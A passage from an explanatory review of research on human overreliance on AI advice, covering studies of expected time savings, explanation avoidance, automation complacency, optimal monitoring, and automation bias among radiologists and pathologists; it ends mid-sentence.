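The effort and trust accounts overlap when people misjudge what a check would find. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, a right answer earns 50 cents, and a check that takes 3 cents' worth of effort would catch and correct 60% of the mistakes. The check is worth 0.20 × 0.60 × 50 = 6 cents. Someone who thinks they would catch only 20% of the mistakes will value it at 2 cents and skip it. They undervalue the check because they underestimate their own ability, an error the trust account also covers.

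### How much time people expect AI to save

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people know what they gain by using AI for small tasks, in three pre-registered studies with 2,691 American adults. There were 12 kinds of task, each with an easy and a harder version, such as adding two numbers or seven, or naming one Olympic medallist or five. People could do all of them in under five minutes without help. The AI was a chatbot running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

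In one study, some people predicted how much time and effort tasks would take with and without an AI. A separate sample of 1,001 people did the tasks after being randomly assigned to use the AI or work alone. The researchers measured effort as the average of five ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
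| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People predicted well how long the tasks would take without the AI, but with it the tasks took twice as long as they expected. Writing the prompts alone took 48.7 seconds on average, more than people had predicted for the whole task with the AI. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance, and on the easy tasks the AI made people slower (70.2 seconds, compared with 60.2 without it). People correctly predicted how little effort the tasks would take with the AI, but overestimated how much they would take without it.

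Another group imagined getting help from a highly intelligent participant and expected to save only about 11 seconds, so the first group didn't simply assume that any help saves time.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,237 people, who expected the AI to save 68.5 seconds. It saved about 26 seconds on harder tasks and made no clear difference on easy ones. The researchers suggest that people confuse less effort with less time, since a task can feel quick when the AI does most of the thinking.

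The evidence is less clear for longer work. In early 2025 the research organisation METR found that AI made experienced software developers 19% slower, although they had expected it to make them faster. In a follow-up with newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers were 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. The true gain may be larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. People may therefore be less wrong about large tasks today than about adding two numbers.

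Self-reports are still somewhat suspect. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between estimated and measured speed.

### Using AI more than people say they would

Yu and colleagues also compared how often people said they would prefer to use AI with how often people used it. Across all the tasks, one sample chose AI 33% of the time when asked how they would like to do a task. Another sample of 498 people did the tasks with an optional chatbot and used it 47% of the time. On the easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Hardly anyone said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who did that task used the chatbot.

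The researchers compared some people's predictions with what other people did, because someone who has just predicted how they will do a task may try to match the prediction and will already know the task. The study can therefore show that the average prediction was wrong, but not how many people misjudged themselves or by how much. The two samples in the study of time and effort also overlapped by 307 people.

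There are other reasons to be careful with the gap between 33% and 47%. People who preferred to work alone weren't quite predicting that they would never use the chatbot, and the researchers counted anyone who sent it a single message as a user. Some participants had already thought of an answer and were only curious about what the AI would say. The chatbot was also right below the answer box, which people may not have pictured when they stated their preference.

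The time comparison has a similar weakness. Each person who made predictions estimated the time both with and without AI, while each person who did the tasks worked in only one of those ways. Seeing the two estimates side by side may have led the predictors to exaggerate the difference. People assigned to the AI had to use it even if they would normally have worked alone, so they may have been slower with it than people who choose to use it.

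Yu and colleagues conclude that people often use AI when it saves no meaningful time or effort. But in their randomised study, AI reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks, so it must have done so on at least five of the 12 easy ones. In the other two studies, people who used AI reported slightly more effort, but they had chosen to use it, perhaps because they found the tasks harder. Using AI isn't necessarily a mistake for someone who would rather spend ten extra seconds than think about a sum.

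### How using AI once leads to using it again

Yu and colleagues tested whether people correct their estimates as they gain experience. The 592 participants began with two tasks they had to do with AI, two tasks they had to do alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the chatbot available. Those who started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. People who started alone used it about as often as those who filled in the questionnaire, so the difference came from using AI, not from practising without it.

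People who had started with AI were also less convinced that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which using AI makes people overestimate its benefits, which leads them to use it more. But they asked about speed only after the final tasks, when people who had just used the chatbot had a reason to defend their choice. The experiment therefore can't show that a changed belief caused the extra use.

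Habit could explain the result just as well. One participant continued with AI because they were "already using the chatbot". *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), a review of how people use reminders, describes the same pattern without AI. People whom experimenters had first forced to use reminders kept using them when they could choose, and people who had first relied on memory kept relying on it.

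### Choosing to use AI and accepting its mistakes

Yu and colleagues measured whether people chose to use AI, not whether they accepted wrong answers. Someone who asked the chatbot for a sum, checked it and corrected it would count as a user. In their study of time and effort, they also removed incorrect and careless answers before the analysis, so that study can't show whether people who overestimate the savings overrely on AI more.

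The results give the effort account some support. People who used AI and people who didn't both often explained their choice by saying it was faster. People who believed working alone was faster used AI less. However, people who enjoy thinking used AI about as often as people who don't, which is surprising if AI's main attraction is avoiding thought.

Only part of the mistake about savings could carry over to overreliance. In most experiments on overreliance, the AI's answer is already on the screen, so people can't make the mistake of ignoring the time it takes to write a prompt. But they can still overestimate the effort of working out an answer themselves, as people did here by 0.30 points. In the acceptance rule, overestimating effort has the same effect as a real increase in effort, and makes people accept less accurate answers. To test whether this happens, researchers would have to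 ask people how hard they expect a check to be, and then have them do it.

### Too many reminders or too few

Experiments on memory come closer to measuring whether people choose well. In a task that Gilbert and colleagues describe, people have to remember instructions for moving numbered circles around a screen. They can rely on memory for 10 points per correct move, or set reminders and earn fewer points. Someone who wants the most points should switch to reminders when these pay more than

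10 × accuracy from memory / accuracy with reminders.

A person who is 55% accurate from memory and 100% accurate with reminders should switch at 5.5 points. The experimenters measure both accuracies for each person, so they can calculate that person's best strategy.

People usually set too many reminders, partly because they underrate their memory. In an experiment in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026), people without training predicted they would get 47% right from memory but got 65%. On average, they should have switched to reminders at 6.7 points but switched at 5.1. Another group first made five predictions about their memory and learned each time how far off they were. Their average error in switching was about half as large (0.8 points instead of 1.6). The pattern was similar in a second experiment with 416 people, and making predictions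 without feedback did not help.

Underrating one's memory explains only part of the overuse of reminders. Gilbert and colleagues report that even a group that overrated its memory used too many, and that paying people for their performance reduced the excess without removing it. They attribute part of the excess to a wish to avoid mental effort. But someone who finds remembering tiring could sensibly give up a point or two to avoid it. The formula for the best number of reminders is based only on points, so using more than that number doesn't prove that someone made a mistake.

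*Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test whether people value reminders correctly without knowing how much they dislike the effort involved. Suppose reminders raise a person's chance of completing a survey from 60% to 80%. An extra dollar of bonus is then worth 80 cents to them with reminders and 60 cents without, so each extra dollar should make the reminders worth 20 cents more. If the bonus rises from $3 to $12 and the chances stay the same, the person should be willing to pay 0.20 × $9 = $1.80 more for the reminders. Their dislike of the effort affects what the reminders are worth at a given bonus, but once the two chances are known, it doesn't affect how quickly that value rises with the bonus.

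They applied this reasoning in three experiments, none of which involved AI. In one, 1,373 students on an online coding course could use a planning tool to help them finish lessons. In another, 2,306 people said what they would pay for reminders about a future survey. In the third, 1,465 people judged whether an image contained more correct or incorrect equations, and could pay to make the task easier. In all three, people wanted the help more when they were paid more for accuracy or completion, but the increase was too small. Experience and feedback did not reliably correct this.

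In Chicago Booth's *Paying attention may be more valuable than you think*, Eric Zwick, one of the researchers, describes a scale from completely clueless to a perfect calculator. He places people "maybe one-third of the way toward the human computer".

People set too many reminders for the circles and undervalued reminders for the survey. The tasks were very different, since people had to remember the circles for seconds and the survey for up to six weeks, but the results show that misjudging effort doesn't always lead to the same mistake. Someone who overestimates the effort of checking will overrely on AI, and someone who underestimates it may check more than is worthwhile. Unless researchers measure people's estimates separately, they can use the mixed account to explain either result after the fact, as they can with resource-rational analysis.

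### Avoiding explanations

People may also skip a check because they would rather not know what it would show. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had people act as loan officers for a private American lender that was making real $10,000 loans. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, gives the sample size as 2,512. For each pair of borrowers, an AI rated one as less than 10% likely to default and the other as more than 90% likely. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both.

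Many participants in a loan study could choose whether to see an AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% chose to see the prediction but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 if the loan was repaid. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, people whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

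The explanation could reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for being a woman or not being white. People who learned this were more likely to override the AI, which could cost them their bonus. If they didn't read the explanation, they could follow the AI's profitable advice with a clearer conscience. To test this interpretation, Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, planned a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. In that version, the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished. People were therefore avoiding the explanation because of what they might learn about discrimination, not because of the effort of reading it.

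Following the AI wasn't overreliance here, since its advice was the best way to get the loans repaid. But the experiment shows that a bonus can make people look less closely at an AI's reasoning. The bonus rewarded repayment, so an explanation that led people to approve a riskier borrower could only reduce their chance of earning it. Paying for results encourages people to examine an AI's reasoning only if they expect that to improve the results.

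### Undervaluing explanations

The second experiment in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) removed the conflict between money and fairness. Participants guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and earned more if they were right. An AI had labelled the borrower high-risk, and participants said how much they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main reason. They then received a private note saying that the borrower had spent a two-year employment gap on an accredited training programme. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job. After reading the note, participants stated a price again.

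The note made the explanation more useful. If the AI had labelled the borrower high-risk because of the gap, the label was probably misleading, but if it had some other reason, the label still deserved attention. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter:

| Main reason for the label | How often this is the reason | Chance of default without the note | Chance of default given the note |
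|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Something else | 50% | 80% | 80% |

Without the note, a participant should guess "default" whatever the explanation says, so the explanation can satisfy curiosity but can't improve the guess. With the note but no explanation, the chance of default is 45%, so the best guess is "repaid", which is right 55% of the time. With both, the participant can guess "repaid" if the gap was the reason and "default" if it wasn't, and be right 85% of the time, 30 percentage points more than with the note alone.

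Yet after reading the note, people offered 25.6% less for the explanation. Chan attributes this to a failure of contingent reasoning (working out in advance what one would do in each possible case). People may have thought they had already learned from the note what was wrong with the label. When people worked through the two cases in a short tutorial, their offers rose by 23.7% instead.

Everyone stated a price both before and after the note, so people might have offered less the second time just because they had lost interest, but that can't explain why offers rose with the tutorial. The tutorial might have worked partly by hinting that the explanation was worth buying, though it did so by showing people when they would need it. Reading the one-line explanation took little effort, so effort probably isn't why offers were low.

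The same research therefore found that people deliberately avoid explanations and also underestimate their value. A tutorial helps correct the underestimate, but it would do little for loan officers who already suspect what an explanation will show. They might look at explanations only if their employer required it or someone else audited the decisions.

### Responding to rewards without choosing well

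The maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that people rely on an AI less when the bonus is larger, but it did not show that they check as much as would be best for them. The person at the start of this section also relies on the AI less as the reward rises, but still makes the wrong choice at every reward between $0.20 and $0.40. Resource-rational analysis can justify stopping early only if people have a reasonable idea of how much effort further thought would take and what it would achieve.

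Researchers could test this by applying the method of Bronchetti and colleagues to the mazes. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on hard mazes by about 40 percentage points, and the AI was wrong on a fifth of the mazes. If everyone who rejected a wrong suggestion then found the right exit, and the path made no difference when the AI was right, the path would raise accuracy by 0.20 × 40 = 8 percentage points. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents should then make the path worth about 0.08 × 49 = 3.9 cents more to people. If people offered only one cent more, they would be undervaluing an easier check, however much they disliked tracing paths. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured what people would give up for the path, but didn't vary the reward when they did so.

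Even someone who correctly judges the effort and value of checking may check less than their employer would like. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a model in which some workers hand tasks to an AI without checking the results because they gain too little from checking, and the quality of their work falls. In the model, paying extra for checking leads more workers to check and narrows the range of cases in which quality falls. But an employer can pay only for checking it can observe, so it might also pay someone who opens every source without reading it.

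## Why checking declines when the AI is usually right

People learn from experience how useful checking is, but when an AI is usually right, most checks find nothing. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a check catches 60% of its mistakes. Then only about three checks in a hundred will find a mistake, and there is a 54% chance that 20 checks in a row will find nothing. Checking starts to feel pointless, so people turn to other work and eventually let a mistake through. If nobody notices it, they have no reason to start checking again.

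This can happen without any AI. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation and rail safety, describes a near miss involving British track workers in 2015. The team had walked back from their work site while trains were still running, and because nothing had gone wrong, they assumed it would be fine to do the same after lunch. Afterwards, they all agreed that complacency had played a part.

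### How people stop learning

Suppose a check costs someone 2 cents' worth of effort and always finds a mistake if there is one, and catching a mistake is worth 40 cents. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 5% of the AI's answers are wrong. The AI is in fact wrong 10% of the time. The person starts with the correct estimate but isn't very sure of it, as if they had seen ten answers and one had been wrong. After n checks that reveal k mistakes, their estimate of the AI's error rate is

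(1 + k) / (10 + n).

If the first 11 checks find no mistakes, the estimate falls to 1/21, or 4.8%, and the person stops checking. The chance of this is 0.9^11, so 31% of people who start with the right belief would stop checking after 11 answers, even though it is still worthwhile. Some of the others would stop later, after a longer run of right answers. Once they stop, their estimate stays the same, however many mistakes they accept.

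People who overestimate the AI's error rate keep checking and learn that it is better than they thought, while those who underestimate it stop checking and never discover their mistake. Experience therefore corrects too little trust more reliably than too much, unless people learn the right answers in some other way, as some participants did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Stopping after 11 checks is also shortsighted. By the person's own estimate, the next check would cost 2 cents and return 0.048 × 40 = 1.9 cents on average. For a net loss of about a tenth of a cent, they could keep learning about an AI they may use thousands of times. A sensible person would keep checking at least a few answers, even when each check seems slightly unprofitable.

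### Constant and changing reliability

Psychologists who study automation call this decline in monitoring "complacency". *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on it, in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target in position and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch them.

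For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the automation detected stayed constant, at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were much worse at noticing its failures than people with changing automation. When participants' only task was to monitor the system, they were very good at noticing the automation's failures, whether or not its reliability changed.

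The study compared steady with changing reliability, not high with low, so it doesn't show that a more reliable system makes people less careful. The result fits the idea that people stop checking once they think they know how a system behaves. When reliability keeps changing, the system's performance over the last ten minutes is a poor guide to the next ten, so people have more reason to keep checking.

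The result for monitoring alone shows that people could see the failures, but they missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. These were errors of omission. Students in the flight simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues also had to steer, and they made the same kind of error.

Later work explained the decline in checking mainly by attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. On this view, someone can accept an automated answer without judging it because they are attending to something else.

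Complacency is hard to assign to one of the three accounts. Attention may drift out of habit, because people trust the automation too much, or because they have decided that steering matters more than checking it. In a conference paper that Aerossurance quotes, Gemma Innes-Jones of the consultancy LR Scandpower proposed dropping the word "complacency" and asking instead whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. The first possibility roughly matches the trust account, and the second the effort account.

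### How often should someone check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000, and Moray again in 2003, that missed failures don't show complacency. A person with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an optimal monitor would look at the automated system, then find that people look less often. Calling people complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design", as Moray and Inagaki write in a passage quoted by Aerossurance.

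A small example shows what an optimal monitor would do. An automated system fails at random, once every 100 minutes on average. Each failure costs 4 cents a minute until the operator notices it. Each look at the system costs 2 cents, because the operator has to neglect another task. If the operator looks every T minutes, a failure lasts T/2 minutes on average before they notice it. With r failures per minute, a cost of h for each minute a failure lasts and a cost of c for each look, the total cost per minute is

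c/T + r × h × T/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/(r × h)). Here that is √(4/0.04), or 10 minutes. If failures become four times rarer, the best interval doubles to 20 minutes.

| Minutes between looks | Cost per hour, one failure per 100 minutes | Cost per hour, one failure per 400 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 cents | 25.5 cents |
| 10 | **24 cents** | 15 cents |
| 20 | 30 cents | **12 cents** |
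| 40 | 51 cents | 15 cents |

Suppose an experimenter counts a failure as missed unless the operator notices it within five minutes. The best operator of the less reliable system checks it every ten minutes and misses half of the failures. The best operator of the more reliable system checks it every 20 minutes and misses three quarters. The experimenter might conclude that the more reliable system had made people complacent, even though both operators checked as often as they should have.

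This is an early version of the dispute between the bias and effort accounts, and Moray's optimal monitor is a rational benchmark of the kind that Hullman and colleagues later asked for. A defender of the 1993 experiments could reply that people whose automation varied in reliability did the same tasks and noticed more failures, so the others could have done better too. But those people had more reason to look, and they had to take the extra attention from something else, perhaps steering or managing fuel, so noticing more failures isn't necessarily a better use of attention.

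### Comparing people with an optimal monitor

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, responded to Moray's challenge by building a model of how often an operator in a flight simulation should look at each task. They applied it to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they should have according to the model, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this doesn't fit complacency, presumably because complacency should grow as people get used to a reliable system.

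This meets part of Moray's standard because it shows that people fell short of an optimum, but people can do that by checking too often as well as too rarely. In the table above, someone who checks the less reliable system every five minutes wastes as much as someone who checks it every 20.

The result also depends on how the researchers define the optimum. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, but in the example above, people should look at a more reliable system less often. The models count different losses, and participants may not have cared about the same ones as the researchers.

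In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi and colleagues (2019) later recorded where 96 people looked while watching several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. People divided their attention about equally among the three reliability levels and noticed failures about equally often at each. They did worse when they had more work to do.

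If the displays differed only in how often they failed, the square-root formula would give the 70% display about 2.4 times as many looks as the 95% display. People looked equally at all three, so by that standard they looked too little at the worst display or too much at the best one. Looking equally might be exactly right by Bagheri and Jamieson's standard. People didn't neglect the most reliable display in favour of the others, although a simple theory of complacency would predict that they would.

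Foroughi and colleagues also found that people failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws people's attention, but they can discover a miss only by looking when nothing seems wrong. For the same reason, people are probably more likely to overlook something an AI leaves out of a summary than a strange claim it adds.

Even a perfect record of where people look wouldn't show whether they were at fault for missing a failure, because people can look at a display without taking it in. Judging fault also requires knowing what people neglect while they look, and researchers rarely know this. Moray's standard is the right one for judging fault, but it is much harder to apply than counting missed failures. A cockpit designer may not need to apply it, since the failures are dangerous whether or not missing them was reasonable.

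### Learning and tiredness

Complacency may also come from simple learning, without a bias or a choice about effort. Farrell and Lewandowsky (2000), in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, simulated operators with a connectionist model, a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the effect of changing reliability, and the effect of returning manual control to operators from time to time. This shows that learned habits could be enough to produce complacency, but not that they do so in people.

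Tiredness may also explain why people check less. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, review research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, and report that it declines reliably over time and that motivating people often doesn't prevent this. If people run out of capacity, paying them more to check will help less than the effort account predicts, and giving them shorter shifts may help more. But tiredness doesn't easily explain the 1993 results, because people who only had to watch the automation noticed its failures very efficiently.

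### Do long experiments produce overreliance?

Most experiments on AI advice give participants a long series of similar cases. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave each person 50 reviews to judge. If people become complacent as they go, these experiments may overstate how much people rely on AI when they use it only occasionally.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this with 47 people, who read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. An AI's prediction appeared above each biography, and some participants also saw highlighted words that explained it. The researchers divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction, to measure overreliance as the series went on. Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while the others waited at least an hour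 between blocks.

In the single session, overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, according to the researchers' statistical model. The time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Practice could explain why people became faster, but it shouldn't have made them accept more mistakes. They also agreed with the AI more often overall, so they weren't getting better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones.

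If the long series caused the rise in overreliance, breaks should have helped, but they made no clear difference. Overreliance rose just as fast among people who had breaks and saw explanations, and fell slightly among those who had breaks but no explanations. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into this difference, because each combination had only about 12 people. When they compared each person's average across all 50 biographies, neither breaks nor explanations had a significant effect.

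The breaks may not have been restful. Participants received a link to each new block on WhatsApp, with a reminder if they took more than a day, and some complained about the number of sessions. Growing trust in the AI could also explain the rise in overreliance, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and it would affect both groups.

The experiment doesn't show why overreliance rose, but the long series can't have caused most of the overreliance, because people were already accepting almost half of the wrong predictions in the first block. They would probably have made some of these mistakes on their own, but the researchers didn't measure how people did without the AI.

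How much the rise matters depends on how often someone uses the AI. Someone who asks for advice once a week may behave more like participants in the first block. A content moderator who reviews hundreds of posts a day may be well past the fiftieth case by mid-morning, so even a long experiment may understate how much moderators rely on the AI.

### When people see others skipping checks

People also learn from what their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates how checking might rise and fall across a group. The simulation uses no data from real people, so it can show what follows from its assumptions, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

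The group consists of 400 simulated people who each do 100 tasks. They can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. A right answer scores 1, a partly right one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. An option's value U is the score they expect from it minus the effort it takes, and they choose it with probability proportional to e^(10U), so they usually but not always pick the best option. Checking shows them how good the AI's answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives them weaker evidence that makes the AI look better than it is.

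Biswas first let people learn from their neighbours' experiences with the AI. Their beliefs became more alike, but on average they relied on the AI about as much as before. Biswas then added social proof, which makes accepting answers unchecked more attractive when neighbours do it. If a share π of someone's neighbours accepted answers unchecked in the last round, the value of doing so rises by s × π, where s is the strength of social proof.

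Social proof greatly reduced checking when the AI was poor and the tasks were hard. People checked 29% of the time without social proof, 4% of the time with s at 0.3, and almost never with s at 0.6.

This assumes that neighbours have a strong influence. When s is 0.3 and all of a person's neighbours accept answers unchecked, the odds that the person will do the same instead of checking rise by a factor of e^3, or about 20. Because Biswas built in this pull towards unchecked use, the simulation shows how far it could spread but can't test whether it exists.

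In a simplified version of the model where everyone is identical, a group can suddenly stop checking. In the full simulation, differences between people made the decline gradual. Biswas points out that a gradual decline would be harder to notice in a real workplace.

Biswas also tried three remedies, with s at 0.3:

| Remedy | Largest change in the value of an option | Share of tasks checked |
|---|---|---|
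| None | – | 4% |
| Checking takes a quarter of the effort | 0.15 | 12% |
| Social proof is 40% weaker | 0.12 | 17% |
| People see their neighbours checking | 1.00 | 100% |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier. But seeing neighbours check, the remedy that worked best, was also by far the strongest. It could add up to 1.00 to the value of checking, as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, and weaker versions worked only partly. The other two remedies were about equally strong and had fairly similar effects. In a separate analysis of the same setting, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other factor Biswas varied.

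Biswas suggests testing the model by varying whether people can see their colleagues checking an AI's answers or skipping the check. Researchers would also need to ask people how accurate they think the AI is, because seeing colleagues skip checks may convince them that it is reliable. That would support the trust account, whereas in Biswas's model social proof makes people check less even if their beliefs about the AI stay the same.

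## Professionals: do expertise and high stakes remove overreliance?

Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers or students doing unfamiliar tasks for small sums. A radiologist who reads mammograms every day should be better at spotting an AI's mistakes, need less effort to check for them, and care more about missing one. On the effort account, all three should reduce overreliance. On the strict bias account, experts should overrely about as much as anyone else, because skill and the wish to be right don't stop people from anchoring on an answer they have seen. On the trust account, experts who are confident in their own judgment should accept fewer of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

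Skill also changes what a rational person would do. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a trainee 75% and a specialist 90%. Under Holstein and colleagues' acceptance rule, the trainee should accept the AI's answer even if working out their own takes no effort. If a right diagnosis is worth $2 to the specialist, they should work out their own answer as long as avoiding the effort is worth less than (0.90 − 0.80) × $2 = 20 cents to them. Time pressure or a heavy caseload can raise that value above 20 cents, because each minute spent on one scan leaves less time for the next. An overworked specialist may then accept as many wrong answers as the trainee.

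Experiments with professionals test expertise much better than they test high stakes, because researchers can recruit experts more easily than they can create high stakes. The experiments mostly use old scans and invented patients, so a doctor who makes a mistake harms nobody.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do about a finding in the breast. A simulated AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

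| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half of the time when the AI was wrong, even though they had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

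Experience seems to have made the radiologists better at judging the suggestions. All three groups agreed with about 80% of the correct suggestions, so the most experienced radiologists did better on the wrong ones without rejecting more of the right ones. At the rates in the table, inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of the 40 later mammograms right and very experienced ones about 71%. The AI was right on 70% of them, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by always copying it.

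The experiment can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because it didn't include radiologists working without AI for comparison, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate even without a wrong suggestion. The scale also has several categories, so a radiologist could give a wrong rating that differed from the AI's.

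Mistaken trust probably explains part of the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the first ten suggestions served to establish the system's credibility. After ten right answers, someone who began with no idea of the AI's accuracy would put it at 11/12, or 92%, by a standard rule for estimating from a short record. The AI was right only 70% of the time after that. But every group saw the same ten suggestions, so those suggestions can't explain why the most experienced radiologists did so much better.

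In another experiment, experience seemed to remove the effect. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined scans of brain arteries with and without an AI that sometimes marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans that the AI had falsely marked as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the marks. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 60% and 47%, and for very experienced readers they were 63% both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

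Experts may be more easily misled when an AI misses something than when it raises a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten mammography readers judged 60 cases alone, and again with a commercial AI at least six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader caught 71% alone but only 39% with the AI. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI wrongly marked something, however, readers correctly cleared more with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

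The way the AI displayed its findings may explain the surprising second result. It marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so some of its "false alarms" had low scores that may have reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram, the AI's marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly flagged that mammogram on their own, but only two did after seeing the scores.

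The eye-tracking data give some support to the effort account. On cancers the AI missed, readers made slightly fewer fixations (0.44 per second instead of 0.47) and slightly shorter ones (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). But these changes look too small to explain a 32-point fall in detection by themselves. Readers may have looked at a cancer and decided it was nothing because the AI had not marked it.

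That decision would often be sensible in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare and an AI is usually right when it treats a case as negative. In this test, 14 of the 20 cases that the AI treated as negative contained cancer. Readers who kept their usual expectations would have trusted its negative results far too much.

### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured automation bias and anchoring separately and tested the effect of time pressure. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI two weeks later. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a real system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

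| Average error in percentage points | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The AI made the pathologists more accurate on average, but it also seemed to cause some new mistakes. To count these, Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with the AI, a pathologist switched from the correct side of the cut-off to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. The researchers call this an automation bias rate of 7%. In another 29 judgments, correct advice led a pathologist to fix a mistake.

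The 7% is much lower than an overreliance rate would be, because in most of the 560 judgments the pathologists could not have made this mistake. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the cut-off for five of the 20 images, and pathologists working alone had been right in 100 of those 140 judgments. They would then have given up 38 of the 100 right answers, an overreliance rate of 38%. But some of the changes probably had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who says 30% one day may well say 20% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without the AI to measure how often this happens.

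Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. The usual measure, called the weight of advice, is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If someone first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30%, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one.

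A positive weight isn't necessarily a bias, because averaging two imperfect estimates usually improves accuracy. If the errors of the two are independent and neither is systematically too high or low, the best weight for the AI is

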